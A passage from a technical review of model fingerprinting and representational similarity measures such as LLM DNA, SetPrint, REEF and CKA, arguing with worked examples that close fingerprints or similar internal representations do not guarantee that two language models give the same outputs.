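Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes were probably correct. For example, it linked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Qwen3-8B, a family connection missing from the Hugging Face records. But the same list of "undocumented relationships" also pairs Falcon-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which come from different organisations.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the choice of prompts matters by computing the distances between models twice, from two sets of prompts with no benchmark in common. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.78, so one accounts for about 61% of the variance in the other. A good part of what the fingerprint measures therefore changes with the prompts, and their conclusion that the structure of the fingerprints does not depend on the prompts is too strong.

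Prompts made of random words, such as "disdain chapel intention gymnast", worked about as well as the benchmark questions, with an AUC of 0.987. This makes tracing models easier, because nobody has to design the test. A model's responses to these prompts can reveal its family, but they have little to do with whether it answers a customer's questions correctly.

These experiments are good evidence that response fingerprints can identify a model's relatives, but none of them tests whether two models with close fingerprints give the same answers to individual prompts. They are also poorly suited to the customer's question about compression. Wu and colleagues ran their larger models in 8-bit form to save memory, so the "original" fingerprints for those models already came from compressed copies.

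### Comparing how responses change

Independently developed models can give similar answers to the same question, so similar answers are weak evidence of common descent. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, therefore compare how two models' answers change when the prompt changes. They take four coding prompts and make four altered versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. Each model answers all 20 prompts ten times, giving 200 responses per model.

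SetPrint averages the ten embeddings for each version and subtracts the average for the unaltered prompt. It scales each of the 16 differences to length 1, giving vectors $r_i^A$ for model A and $r_i^B$ for model B. The score is

$$\tau(A,B) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \left\langle r_i^A - \bar r^A,\; r_i^B - \bar r^B \right\rangle,$$

where $\bar r^A$ and $\bar r^B$ are the averages of the 16 vectors and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A high score means that the same typing errors push both models' answers in the same directions.

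SetPrint depends on pairing the prompts. When Han and colleagues shuffled one model's changes so that they no longer matched the other's, the AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.494, which is no better than chance. The two earlier methods also depend on pairing, but subtracting the baseline answer can hide differences in a new way. If every average embedding for model B equals model A's plus the same constant vector, the constant cancels out and the changes match exactly. This might happen if model B added the same misleading disclaimer to every answer. Scaling the changes to length 1 also hides their size, so a model whose answer barely changes after a typing error can match one whose answer changes completely.

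Han and colleagues compared the methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark with 13 source models and 149 targets. They ran SetPrint and LLM DNA themselves and took REEF's figures from an earlier paper. The last column shows how many derived models each method detected while wrongly flagging at most 1% of unrelated ones.

| Method | Data used | AUC | Derived models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetPrint | Responses | 0.776 | 40% |
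| LLM DNA with a trained classifier | Responses | 0.806 | 29% |
| REEF | Internal activations | 0.896 | 63% |

LLM DNA did much worse on LeaFBench than in its creators' test. The LeaFBench result comes from the developers of a rival method, but it suggests that the 0.992 in the original test was partly due to easy pairs.

### Lineage against equivalence

LeaFBench counts a model as derived from its source even if someone has fine-tuned it, quantized it or changed its decoding settings. To score well, a method must therefore match the model to its source despite these changes. The customer in the first section instead wants a test that detects when compression or different settings alter the answers.

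A lineage test succeeds if a fine-tuned model stays closer to its parent than unrelated models do. The fingerprint must therefore be less sensitive to what fine-tuning changes than to a difference in origin. But people fine-tune models to change their behaviour, so a threshold that matches every descendant to its parent will match models that were deliberately made to act differently.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares models by their internal activations instead of their responses. It runs two models on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and computes the CKA between their activations. Compared with Llama-2-7B, models derived from it scored 0.96 on average and unrelated models 0.24. The derived models included a 4-bit copy, a version trained for chat and Code Llama, which Meta trained further on programming. Because all three fall in the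 same high-scoring group, a customer can't use the score to distinguish a compressed substitute from a specialised coding model.

Zhang and colleagues present this stability as a strength, which it is for tracing stolen models. They report that REEF still works after a model is fine-tuned on up to 700 billion tokens, loses up to 90% of its parameters, or is merged with other models. They also prove that CKA stays the same when the coordinates of the activations are reordered or all multiplied by the same positive constant, so a thief can't hide a model that way.

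High CKA isn't reliable evidence of lineage either. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of random vectors, each with 200 samples in 8,192 dimensions, and got a CKA of 0.976. Random vectors in that many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. In both sets, each sample is therefore similar only to itself, so the two tables of similarities are nearly the same. For $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, a rough calculation gives a CKA of $d/(d+n)$, which here is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. A corrected version of the CKA formula lowered the score to 0.001.

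The correction didn't fully separate related models from unrelated ones when Tang and colleagues applied it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Related pairs had an average similarity of 0.801 and unrelated pairs 0.646, but the two ranges overlapped. For example, Qwen3-1.7B's base model scored 0.685 against the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version. Among seven unrelated models, similarity averaged 0.69 after training but 0.46 when Tang and colleagues replaced the weights with random values. Training on similar data seems to make models' representations more alike even when the models have no common ancestor.

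Tang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but another team also found REEF useful though imperfect. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 34 models, and REEF ranked the true source first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. Its score for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version was 0.816, well below the 0.96 that Zhang and colleagues reported for the Llama 2 family. A single cutoff for "the same model" would therefore mean different things in different families.

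LLM DNA changes more under fine-tuning than a fingerprint meant only to track lineage would need to. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and measured how far its fingerprint moved. It had moved by 0.69 after 10 examples and by 0.80 after 10,000. A thousand times as much data increased the distance by only 16%, so it is a poor measure of how much training took place. Some of the 0.69 may also be sampling noise, because they sampled one response per prompt and compared the fine-tuned models only with the original's fingerprint. A second run of the unchanged model would have shown how large that noise was.

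Responses often contain enough information to tell closely related models apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell which of two models had written a text, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was 99.6% for Mistral-NeMo 12B and a smaller model distilled from it (trained to imitate it), 74.6% for a similar Llama pair, and 66.4% for two 70B Llama models from successive releases. The Mistral result used only ordinary text embeddings. A lineage score can therefore put two models in the same family even when a test designed to find differences would separate them almost perfectly.

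### What the text encoder can miss

All of these response fingerprints rely on the encoder to put different answers far apart. "You can safely take these two drugs together" and "You cannot safely take these two drugs together" have the same topic and almost the same words. An encoder that mainly represents topic and vocabulary will place them close together, even though they give opposite advice.

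A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose an embedding has a topic part $t$ and, at right angles to it, a part $s$ for the position taken. The two answers point along $t + s$ and $t - s$, so their cosine is

$$\frac{\|t\|^2 - \|s\|^2}{\|t\|^2 + \|s\|^2}.$$

If $s$ is a tenth as long as $t$, the cosine is 0.98, so two models could contradict each other on every prompt and still have a mean cosine of 0.98. Adding prompts or reporting the worst one would not help, because the average already describes each prompt accurately. This ratio is invented, and real encoders will differ, but anyone using a fingerprint can check by embedding a few pairs of opposed answers from their own field.

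Encoders can also exaggerate differences between models. Modarres and colleagues used embeddings to identify which of eight models had written a response, with 66.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50.9% after they removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capital letters and punctuation, so the embeddings partly reflected style. Two models that give the same advice, one in bullet points and one in plain paragraphs, may therefore look further apart than two models that give different advice in the same format.

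Comparing full response distributions instead of average responses fixes a different problem. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, count two models as different if their response distributions differ on any query, and measure the distance between the distributions of embedded responses. This distance can separate the model that always replies 50 from the one that replies 0 or 100. Their strongest theorem requires an encoder that never gives two different texts the same vector, and they note that modern encoders come close to this. But the vectors for two different texts can still be very near each other, and their similarity score is then almost as high as it would be for identical texts.

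The distances that Wu and colleagues obtained with three encoders had correlations above 0.75. This agreement makes it less likely that the results are a quirk of one encoder, but all three encoders could still place an answer close to its negation.

### What close fingerprints can predict

People who build fingerprints can fairly reply that they rarely need two models to be interchangeable. They want to know which models are worth testing, and a rough guide to behaviour can save a lot of work. Wu and colleagues suggest that an auditor who finds a safety problem in one model should test that model's descendants first.

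Good evidence supports this more modest use. Helm and colleagues mapped 58 models and predicted each one's toxicity and bias from its nearest neighbour on the map. With enough prompts, this worked better than using the average of all the models or the models known to be related by fine-tuning or merging. So response fingerprints can contain information about behaviour that a record of how models are related lacks.

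These fingerprints can also reflect the position a model takes. For the 550 Llama 2 variants, Helm and colleagues added a sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher to each prompt, describing either his scientific work or his support for eugenics. The map, built from 100 other questions about Fisher, separated the two groups and helped predict how often each variant would answer "yes" when asked whether he was great. The encoder evidently preserved that difference, but the added sentences also changed the subject matter of the answers, which is easier to detect than the word "not" alone.

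Fingerprints are also useful for routing, where a system decides which model should answer each question. Wu and colleagues tested a router that used LLM DNA, a general-purpose fingerprint. It sent 67.2% of questions to a model that answered correctly, compared with 60.7% for always using the best single model and 66.5% for a router whose fingerprints had been trained for routing.

Neither toxicity prediction nor routing requires two models to give matching answers. Each model's toxicity score was an average over its responses, so two models can have the same score while producing toxic text on different prompts. A router can also succeed with a fingerprint that only roughly captures what each model is good at.

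The prompts still have to bring out the behaviour being compared. Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 copies of a Llama model on different mixtures of questions and answers. Half of the mixtures included some about politics and government. Ten prompts about politics identified the copies trained on political data about as accurately as 50 prompts on unrelated topics. With ten political prompts, the copies' positions also tracked the amount of political data in their fine-tuning data, but with ten unrelated prompts there was no detectable relationship. A customer who uses a fingerprint to spot changes in medical advice would need to include medical prompts, even if random words are enough to identify the model's family.

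## Why similar internal representations can produce different outputs

The customer's second step is to infer that two models' outputs on an item are close because their representations on that item are close. For response fingerprints, this inference depended on the text encoder, but for hidden activations it depends on the readout, the part of the model that turns a representation into an output. Scores that compare activations don't include the readout, so two models can get a perfect score and still answer differently.

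### How linear CKA works

The most common score for comparing activations is linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let $X$ be a table of the first model's activations, with one row per item and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for the second model. The models can have different numbers of neurons, but the items must be the same. After subtracting each column's mean,

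$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number comes from the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which hold the inner product of every pair of items. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, each read as one long vector.

Take four items and two neurons:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ -1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ -2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

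The only difference is that the first neuron responds twice as strongly in the second model. The columns already average zero. $X^\top X$ has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, $Y^\top Y$ has 8 and 2, $Y^\top X$ has 4 and 2, and all the other entries are zero. So

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{4^2 + 2^2}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{8^2+2^2}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{68}} \approx 0.86.$$

Multiplying all of $Y$ by ten multiplies the numerator and denominator by 100, so the score stays at 0.86. Rotating the points in $Y$ or swapping its two neurons also leaves the score unchanged, because the inner products between items stay the same. A CKA of 1 means that one cloud of points can be made to match the other exactly by some combination of rotating, flipping, shifting and resizing.

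Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a measure, CKA, that ignores neuron order and orientation, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary and two training runs can arrive at the same geometry in different orientations. But the output of a readout, such as a linear classifier, does depend on orientation. Suppose the classifier answers "yes" to positive scores. If the model reverses the sign of every activation and the classifier stays the same, every "yes" becomes a "no", yet the CKA with the original is still 1.

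Other scores ignore different properties of the representations. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation that brings one set of points closest to the other and measures the distance that remains. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of neurons in each model that correlate as strongly as possible, so it ignores stretching as well as rotation. Nearest-neighbour overlap lists the $k$ items closest to each item in each model and averages the share of items that the two lists have in common.

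| Measure | What it ignores | Result for $X$ and $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation and overall scale | 0.86 (1 is a perfect match) |
| Squared Procrustes distance, after scaling both tables to length 1 | Rotation and overall scale | 0.10 (0 is a perfect match) |
| Mean canonical correlation | Any reversible linear change | 1 (perfect match) |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=2$ | Any change that keeps the nearest neighbours | 0.75 (1 is a perfect match) |

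CCA ignores every reversible linear change to a representation. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score with this property can't distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test items, provided the items' vectors are linearly independent. With 500 prompts and 4,096 neurons, CCA would typically give any two models a perfect similarity score.

### Identical representations, different answers

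Suppose two models produce the same representation for every item, and these vectors are spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin. Each model answers "yes" when the inner product of the representation with its own weight vector is positive, and "no" otherwise. Its decision boundary is a line through the origin, perpendicular to the weight vector.

If the two weight vectors are at an angle of $\theta$ degrees, so are the two boundaries. The models disagree on the items between the boundaries, which fill two opposite wedges, each $\theta$ degrees wide. The share of items on which they disagree is therefore

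$$\frac{2\theta}{360} = \frac{\theta}{180}.$$

At 36 degrees, the models disagree on 20% of items, even though their CKA, canonical correlations and neighbour overlap are all exactly 1 and their Procrustes distance is 0. Averaging does not cause this disagreement, because the representations match on every item. Reporting the maximum and quantiles alongside the mean, which helped with the first step, would therefore not reveal it.

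The rule also holds in higher dimensions, because only the part of a representation in the plane of the two weight vectors affects either answer. If the representations are spread evenly in all directions, those parts are spread evenly around the plane too.

The two models can also be equally accurate. If the correct boundary lies halfway between theirs, each boundary is 18 degrees off and each model is 90% accurate, but they make mistakes on different inputs.

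Real representations are not evenly spread, so $\theta/180$ doesn't estimate how often real models disagree. The two classifiers disagree only on items in the wedges, and their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many items lie there. Real models can also behave differently when only the output layer changes. In the panda experiment from the first section, compressing that layer alone weakened the model's preference.

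### When the step does hold

If two models have the same representation of an item at the final hidden layer and the same readout, they have the same output distribution for that item, because both apply the same function to the same vector. Under the same sampling settings, they then behave identically on it.

Two models can have matching representations at an earlier layer and still produce different outputs, because the readout from that layer includes all the layers that follow, and those can differ. A language model also computes a new final vector for every token it generates, so to guarantee the same outputs, the vectors must match after every possible beginning of the response, not just on average over the tokens of a text. The representations must also match in the same coordinates. If model B's vectors are a rotated copy of model A's, the outputs agree only if B's readout undoes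 the rotation.

With a shared readout, a near match also gives a usable guarantee. The output layer of a typical language model gives each possible next token $y$ a score, or logit, of $w_y \cdot h + b_y$, where $h$ is the representation. If the two models' representations are at most $\epsilon$ apart, the lead of token $y$ over token $y'$ changes by at most

$$\| w_y - w_{y'} \|\,\epsilon.$$

Suppose $w_y$ and $w_{y'}$ are 2 apart and the representations differ by 0.1. The difference between the two tokens' logits then changes by at most 0.2, so a token that was ahead by more than 0.2 stays ahead. However small the difference $\epsilon$ between the representations is, two tokens can still swap places if their logits are close enough.

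A provider who leaves the output layer uncompressed could use this bound, but would need the plain distance between the two vectors for each item, which a CKA value doesn't provide.

### Changes that CKA barely registers

CKA also weights different parts of a representation very unequally. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) demonstrated this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* using BERT, an early language model. They deleted principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which activations vary, from the activations of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to judge from the remaining activations whether a sentence was positive or negative.

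A measure counted as detecting the damage once its distance exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
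| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The weighted version of CCA detected the damage soonest but failed the test of ignoring differences that don't matter. It rated layer 7 of one BERT model as further from layer 7 of a retrained copy than from any other layer of the original model.

A short calculation shows why CKA reacts so late. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along component $i$. The CKA between the full representation and a version that keeps only some of the components is

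$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} \lambda_i^2}}.$$

CKA squares the variances, so the largest ones dominate. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another hundred have a variance of 1 each. Deleting all hundred small components removes half of the total variance, but CKA only falls to 0.995. The squared Procrustes distance, which ranges from 0 to 2, rises to 0.59.

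A readout can put large weights on those small components. Ding and colleagues didn't measure this directly, because they used a classifier trained afterwards as their probe, not BERT's own readout. Their experiment shows that information had become harder to extract while CKA stayed within the range they treated as normal. They then separately tested how well such distances track differences in behaviour across thousands of comparisons.

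### Changes that CKA exaggerates

CKA can also collapse when almost nothing has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) start with two identical sets of representations and move some of the points in one set a distance $c$ in a single direction. They derive the value that CKA approaches as $c$ grows. If only one of $n$ points moves, their formula becomes

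$$\text{CKA} \to \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|x\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where $x$ is the original position of the point that moved and $D$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the representations effectively use. With 1,000 items, a point of typical length and $D = 25$, the limit is about 0.005. The other 999 representations are still identical.

If the next layer's weight vectors are at right angles to the direction in which a point moves, their inner products with the point stay the same, so the layer's output doesn't change. Davari and colleagues also consider moving one of two classes further from the other, either parallel to the boundary between them or away from it. The same classifier still separates the classes with the same margin, but CKA falls.

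An outlier can also raise the score. If the same item lies extremely far from the others in both models, its entries dominate both tables of inner products. The tables become nearly proportional and CKA approaches 1, regardless of where the other items lie. Davari and colleagues cite a similar finding by Nguyen and colleagues, in which a few dominant images produced high similarity between many layers in large image networks. They also describe an optimization procedure that raises or lowers CKA while leaving a network's behaviour largely unchanged.

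CKA, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether two models behave the same. Anyone who reports CKA should at least recompute it without the most extreme items.

### Later attempts to repair the measure

Several researchers have since tried to build better scores. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, note that replacing the inner product with a wide Gaussian function of distance makes little difference, because the score then approaches linear CKA and can have the same faults. Their method compares each item only with its nearest neighbours. When they moved two clusters of points apart, ordinary CKA kept falling as the distance grew, while their score levelled off at a higher value. On a public benchmark, their score ranked best for image models, but ordinary CKA ranked best for language models.

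*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks, regardless of their geometry. Under this definition, a representation is similar to any reversibly scrambled copy of itself.

These changes address defects in how representations are measured, but they can't fix the second step. The two classifiers in the example have identical representations, with the same neighbours and the same information, so any sensible similarity score must be perfect even though the models disagree on 20% of the items.

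### Separating function from representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how loosely function and representation are connected in a network simple enough to analyse completely. The network has two layers and no nonlinear steps:

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The hidden representation is $h = W_1 x$, and $W_2$ is the readout. Now choose any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$, and replace $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

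$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The network gives the same output for every input, but its representation is now $Qh$. The inner products between items change too, unless $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

In the four-item example, $Q$ doubles the first neuron's activations, so a readout that halves its weight on that neuron gives exactly the original outputs, even though CKA is 0.86. CKA can fall lower with more neurons. If the representations are evenly spread across $d$ neurons, stretching one neuron further brings CKA down towards $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 100 neurons this limit is 0.1, and a readout that shrinks its weight on the stretched neuron to match still gives identical outputs.

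A network can solve the same task perfectly with very different hidden representations. Braun and colleagues, for example, chose weights that arrange these representations in the shape of an elephant. Conversely, changing $W_2$ while keeping $W_1$ fixed makes the network compute a different function from the same representations.

They then divide all the perfect solutions into families. In the most general family, the hidden representations are almost arbitrary, even if the combined map $W_2W_1$ has to be as small as possible. The training data determine a unique table of inner products only if the solution also minimises either the size of the representations and the readout weights, or the size of both layers' weights. These two families generally have different tables, so two networks that compute the same function can get an imperfect score if they come from different families.

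In simulations, Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's representations from another's, a common test in neuroscience. How well the prediction worked depended mainly on which families the two networks came from, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

This raises the question of why separately trained networks so often do develop similar representations. Good performance on new data doesn't explain it, since solutions with almost arbitrary representations can generalise just as well. Nor does robustness to noisy inputs, because input noise adds an error proportional to $\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$, which depends only on the function. Random noise in the weights, however, adds an error that depends on

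$$\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2,$$

where $X$ here holds the inputs, one per column. Only the family with the smallest representations and readout weights minimises this sum. Networks that tolerate noisy weights are therefore pushed towards the same pattern of similarities. Quantization also disturbs the weights, so models that survive it well may be under a similar constraint, but rounding errors are not the independent random noise that the theorem assumes.

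The theorems cover only linear networks. For a nonlinear case, Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. They also disrupted the table of inner products using only changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding neurons that the next layer ignores.

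These networks show what is possible, not what training usually produces. Braun and colleagues point out that gradient descent may itself favour small weights, and therefore the more constrained solutions. A compressed model also starts from the original's weights, so its activations are unlikely to become unrelated to the original's. But rounding changes the output layer and the hidden layers by different amounts, and those changes need not cancel.

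### Nearly equal outputs, different representations

Might equal outputs at least imply similar representations? Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study this converse for a class of models that includes GPT-style language models. Such a model has a vector $f(x)$ for each input and a vector $g(y)$ for each label or token, and gives label $y$ the probability

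$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, then by an established theorem one model's representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The theorem requires the vectors to span the whole space, which is easy to satisfy when a model has many more tokens than dimensions. The two models would then have a perfect CCA score, though their CKA score might be lower.

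With nearly equal probabilities, even this weak link disappears. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs, while their representations stay far from any linear match. A small case with four labels in two dimensions shows how the construction works:

1. In model A, place the label vectors for cat, dog, truck and ship around a circle at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with length $\rho$.
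2. Give every image of a cat a representation of length 1 that points at the cat vector, and do the same for the other labels.
3. Build model B by swapping the dog and truck vectors, and move the dog and truck images along with them.
4. Increase $\rho$ in both models and leave the representations where they are.

Both models always rank the correct label first. They differ only in how they divide the small remaining probability. For a cat image, model A gives truck the lowest probability because truck lies on the opposite side of the circle, while model B gives dog the lowest. As $\rho$ grows, the correct label takes nearly all the probability and this difference shrinks. The KL divergence falls from 0.13 at $\rho = 3$ to about 0.0005 at $\rho = 10$.

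The two models' representations do not become more similar as $\rho$ changes. In model A, the cat and truck representations are opposites, and a linear transformation always sends opposites to opposites. In model B, they are at right angles, so no linear transformation can turn model A's representations into model B's. With equal numbers of images per label, the CKA is 0.5 at every value of $\rho$.

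In a similar simulation, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001.

Changing the sampling temperature can reveal the hidden difference. Raising the temperature is a common way to make a model's answers more varied, and a temperature of 2 divides all the logits by 2. In the four-label example, this has the same effect as halving $\rho$ from 10 to 5, and the KL divergence rises from 0.0005 to 0.033. A customer who finds that two models behave similarly at one temperature therefore can't assume they will at another.

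The evidence from trained models is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice with two-dimensional representations. The cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in the other. The test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two models was above 1.1, so their output distributions were not close. This pair therefore shows that models can perform equally well with different representations, but only the constructed models show that representations can differ when outputs are nearly equal.

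A stricter distance between outputs does limit how much the representations can differ. The *log-likelihood variance distance* compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so it is sensitive to a change in probability from one in a hundred thousand to one in a billion, which barely affects KL divergence. It also adjusts for how much each model's log-probabilities vary, and takes the largest discrepancy over a chosen set of inputs and labels. In the simulation, it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence approached zero.

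Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the representations have $M$ dimensions, their measure of representational difference is at most $2M\epsilon$. Because that measure cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative for two dimensions only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.25, and the two image classifiers were about 1.55 apart. For 4,096 dimensions, $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0001. The theorem establishes a link in principle, but the bound is far too loose to guarantee that large language models have similar representations.

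A low similarity score doesn't prove that the replacement model has a problem. If the two models' output distributions agree closely on the prompts and settings that matter to the customer, a low CKA score is no reason to reject the replacement.

### What similarity scores guarantee about possible readouts

Similarity scores do have a functional meaning, but it concerns readouts that someone could train. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) imagine assigning each item a target number. They collect these targets in a vector $z$ and fit the best linear decoder to each model separately, penalizing large weights. For the version that corresponds to linear CKA, the decoded values are proportional to $XX^\top z$ for the first model and $YY^\top z$ for the second. The inner product of these two vectors measures how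 well the decoders agree.

Harvey and colleagues then average this agreement over random targets that are uncorrelated between items and have equal variance. Apart from a constant factor, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z\right] = \operatorname{tr}\left(XX^\top YY^\top\right) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2,$$

which is the numerator of CKA. The denominator rescales it so that a model's agreement with itself is 1. In the four-item example, the target that contrasts the first two items contributes 16 and the target that contrasts the last two contributes 4, which together make the 20 in the numerator.

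A high average can hide targets on which the decoders don't agree at all. In the earlier example with one large component and a hundred small ones, the two versions had a CKA of 0.995. Their decoders agree for a target that follows the large component. For a target that follows any of the hundred deleted components, the agreement is zero because the second version lacks that component. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst targets, and the worst-case value would show that such a target exists.

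Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee than CKA. Harvey and colleagues show that, after suitable scaling, a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between the decoders' outputs. With a distance of 0.1, for example, the mean squared difference is at most 0.02 on a scale that goes up to 2. But the average difference can also be small when the Procrustes distance is large, if the two tables of similarities differ slightly in many directions at once.

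A distance called GULP aims to cover every task. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, consider all regression tasks up to a fixed size, fit the best predictor to each representation with a penalty on large weights, and define the distance by the task on which the two predictors differ most:

$$d_\lambda = \sup_{\eta}\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left(\beta_\lambda\cdot \phi(x) - \gamma_\lambda\cdot\psi(x)\right)^2}.$$

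Here $\phi(x)$ and $\psi(x)$ are the two representations, $\beta_\lambda$ and $\gamma_\lambda$ are the fitted weights, $\eta$ is the task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Boix-Adserà and colleagues compute this with a formula that adds up the squared differences over a full set of independent tasks instead of taking the largest. A sum of squares is at least as large as its largest term, so the formula gives an upper bound on the worst case, not its exact value. If the computed value is small, the two predictors are close for every task of that size. They are close only on average over inputs, though, so their predictions on individual inputs can still differ.

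In a test with 37 image networks, Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave 5,000 images random labels, fitted a penalised linear regression to predict the labels from each network's representations, and compared the predictions on other images. GULP tracked the differences between predictions better than CKA or CCA when it used the same penalty as the regression. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, it did not. This is a serious limitation for language models, because their output layer is a logistic regression with one class per token.

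The guarantees also concern decoders fitted to the same target, one for each model, rather than the readout a finished model comes with, which may have been fitted to a different target or damaged since. When two models have identical representations, their best decoders are identical for every target, so CKA is 1 and GULP is 0. The two classifiers at 36 degrees still disagree on 20% of items because their weights are not the best weights for the same target. Someone who plans to train new classifiers on top of either model can therefore rely on these scores to some extent, but a customer who buys finished answers depends on the model's existing readout, which the scores don't measure.

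Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose decoding targets to suit a particular comparison instead of averaging over random ones. For a compressed language model, the relevant readout is the output layer. One matrix multiplication and a softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, convert each model's final activations into next-token probabilities. CKA can still help an engineer find the layer where two models begin to diverge, but at the last layer it saves little computation over comparing the outputs.

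## How well similarity scores have predicted behaviour in experiments

A similarity score might predict behaviour even though similar representations don't guarantee similar outputs. Researchers test this by scoring many pairs of models and checking whether higher-scoring pairs behave more alike. Their results range from a strong relationship to none, depending largely on which models they compared and what they counted as behaviour.

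### Early results from image models

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from image models that are now several years old. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) gave such models an odd-one-out task. For each set of three photographs, they computed the cosine between each pair of representations and counted the photograph outside the closest pair as the model's choice. They then compared how often two models made the same choice with the linear CKA between those models. They describe the correlation as high but don't give a coefficient.

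A strong relationship is unsurprising here, because the choices and the CKA scores both come from the same representations, without a readout. The two classifiers in the previous section, whose decision boundaries were 36 degrees apart, would always pick the same odd one out, even though they disagree on 20% of labels.

The same study suggests that one kind of behaviour can be a poor guide to another. Across all the models, accuracy on ImageNet classification had a correlation of only 0.099 with how often a model picked the same odd one out as a person. Two versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training objective scored 77.6% and 77.9% on ImageNet, but matched people's choices 45.8% and 52.8% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and the best achievable score was about 67%.

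*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets, using eight common similarity measures and behavioural measures based on the models' classification decisions, such as whether two models misclassify the same images or confuse the same classes. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance agreed most closely with the behavioural measures. Linear predictivity, which measures how well one model's activations predict another's and is popular in neuroscience, agreed only moderately.

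These decisions came from new linear readouts that Bo and colleagues trained on each model's activations. Their result therefore fits the guarantees about trainable readouts in the previous section, but they didn't test the readouts that trained models already have. Their collection also included untrained networks, which CKA and Procrustes distance separated well from trained ones. This large contrast could account for much of the relationship between similarity scores and behaviour.

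### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark that covers 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. For the tests of predictions, they trained ten models for each combination of architecture and dataset, varying only the random seed. For each of the 45 pairs of models within a combination, they compared the representations at the last hidden layer and counted how often the two models' top predictions differed.

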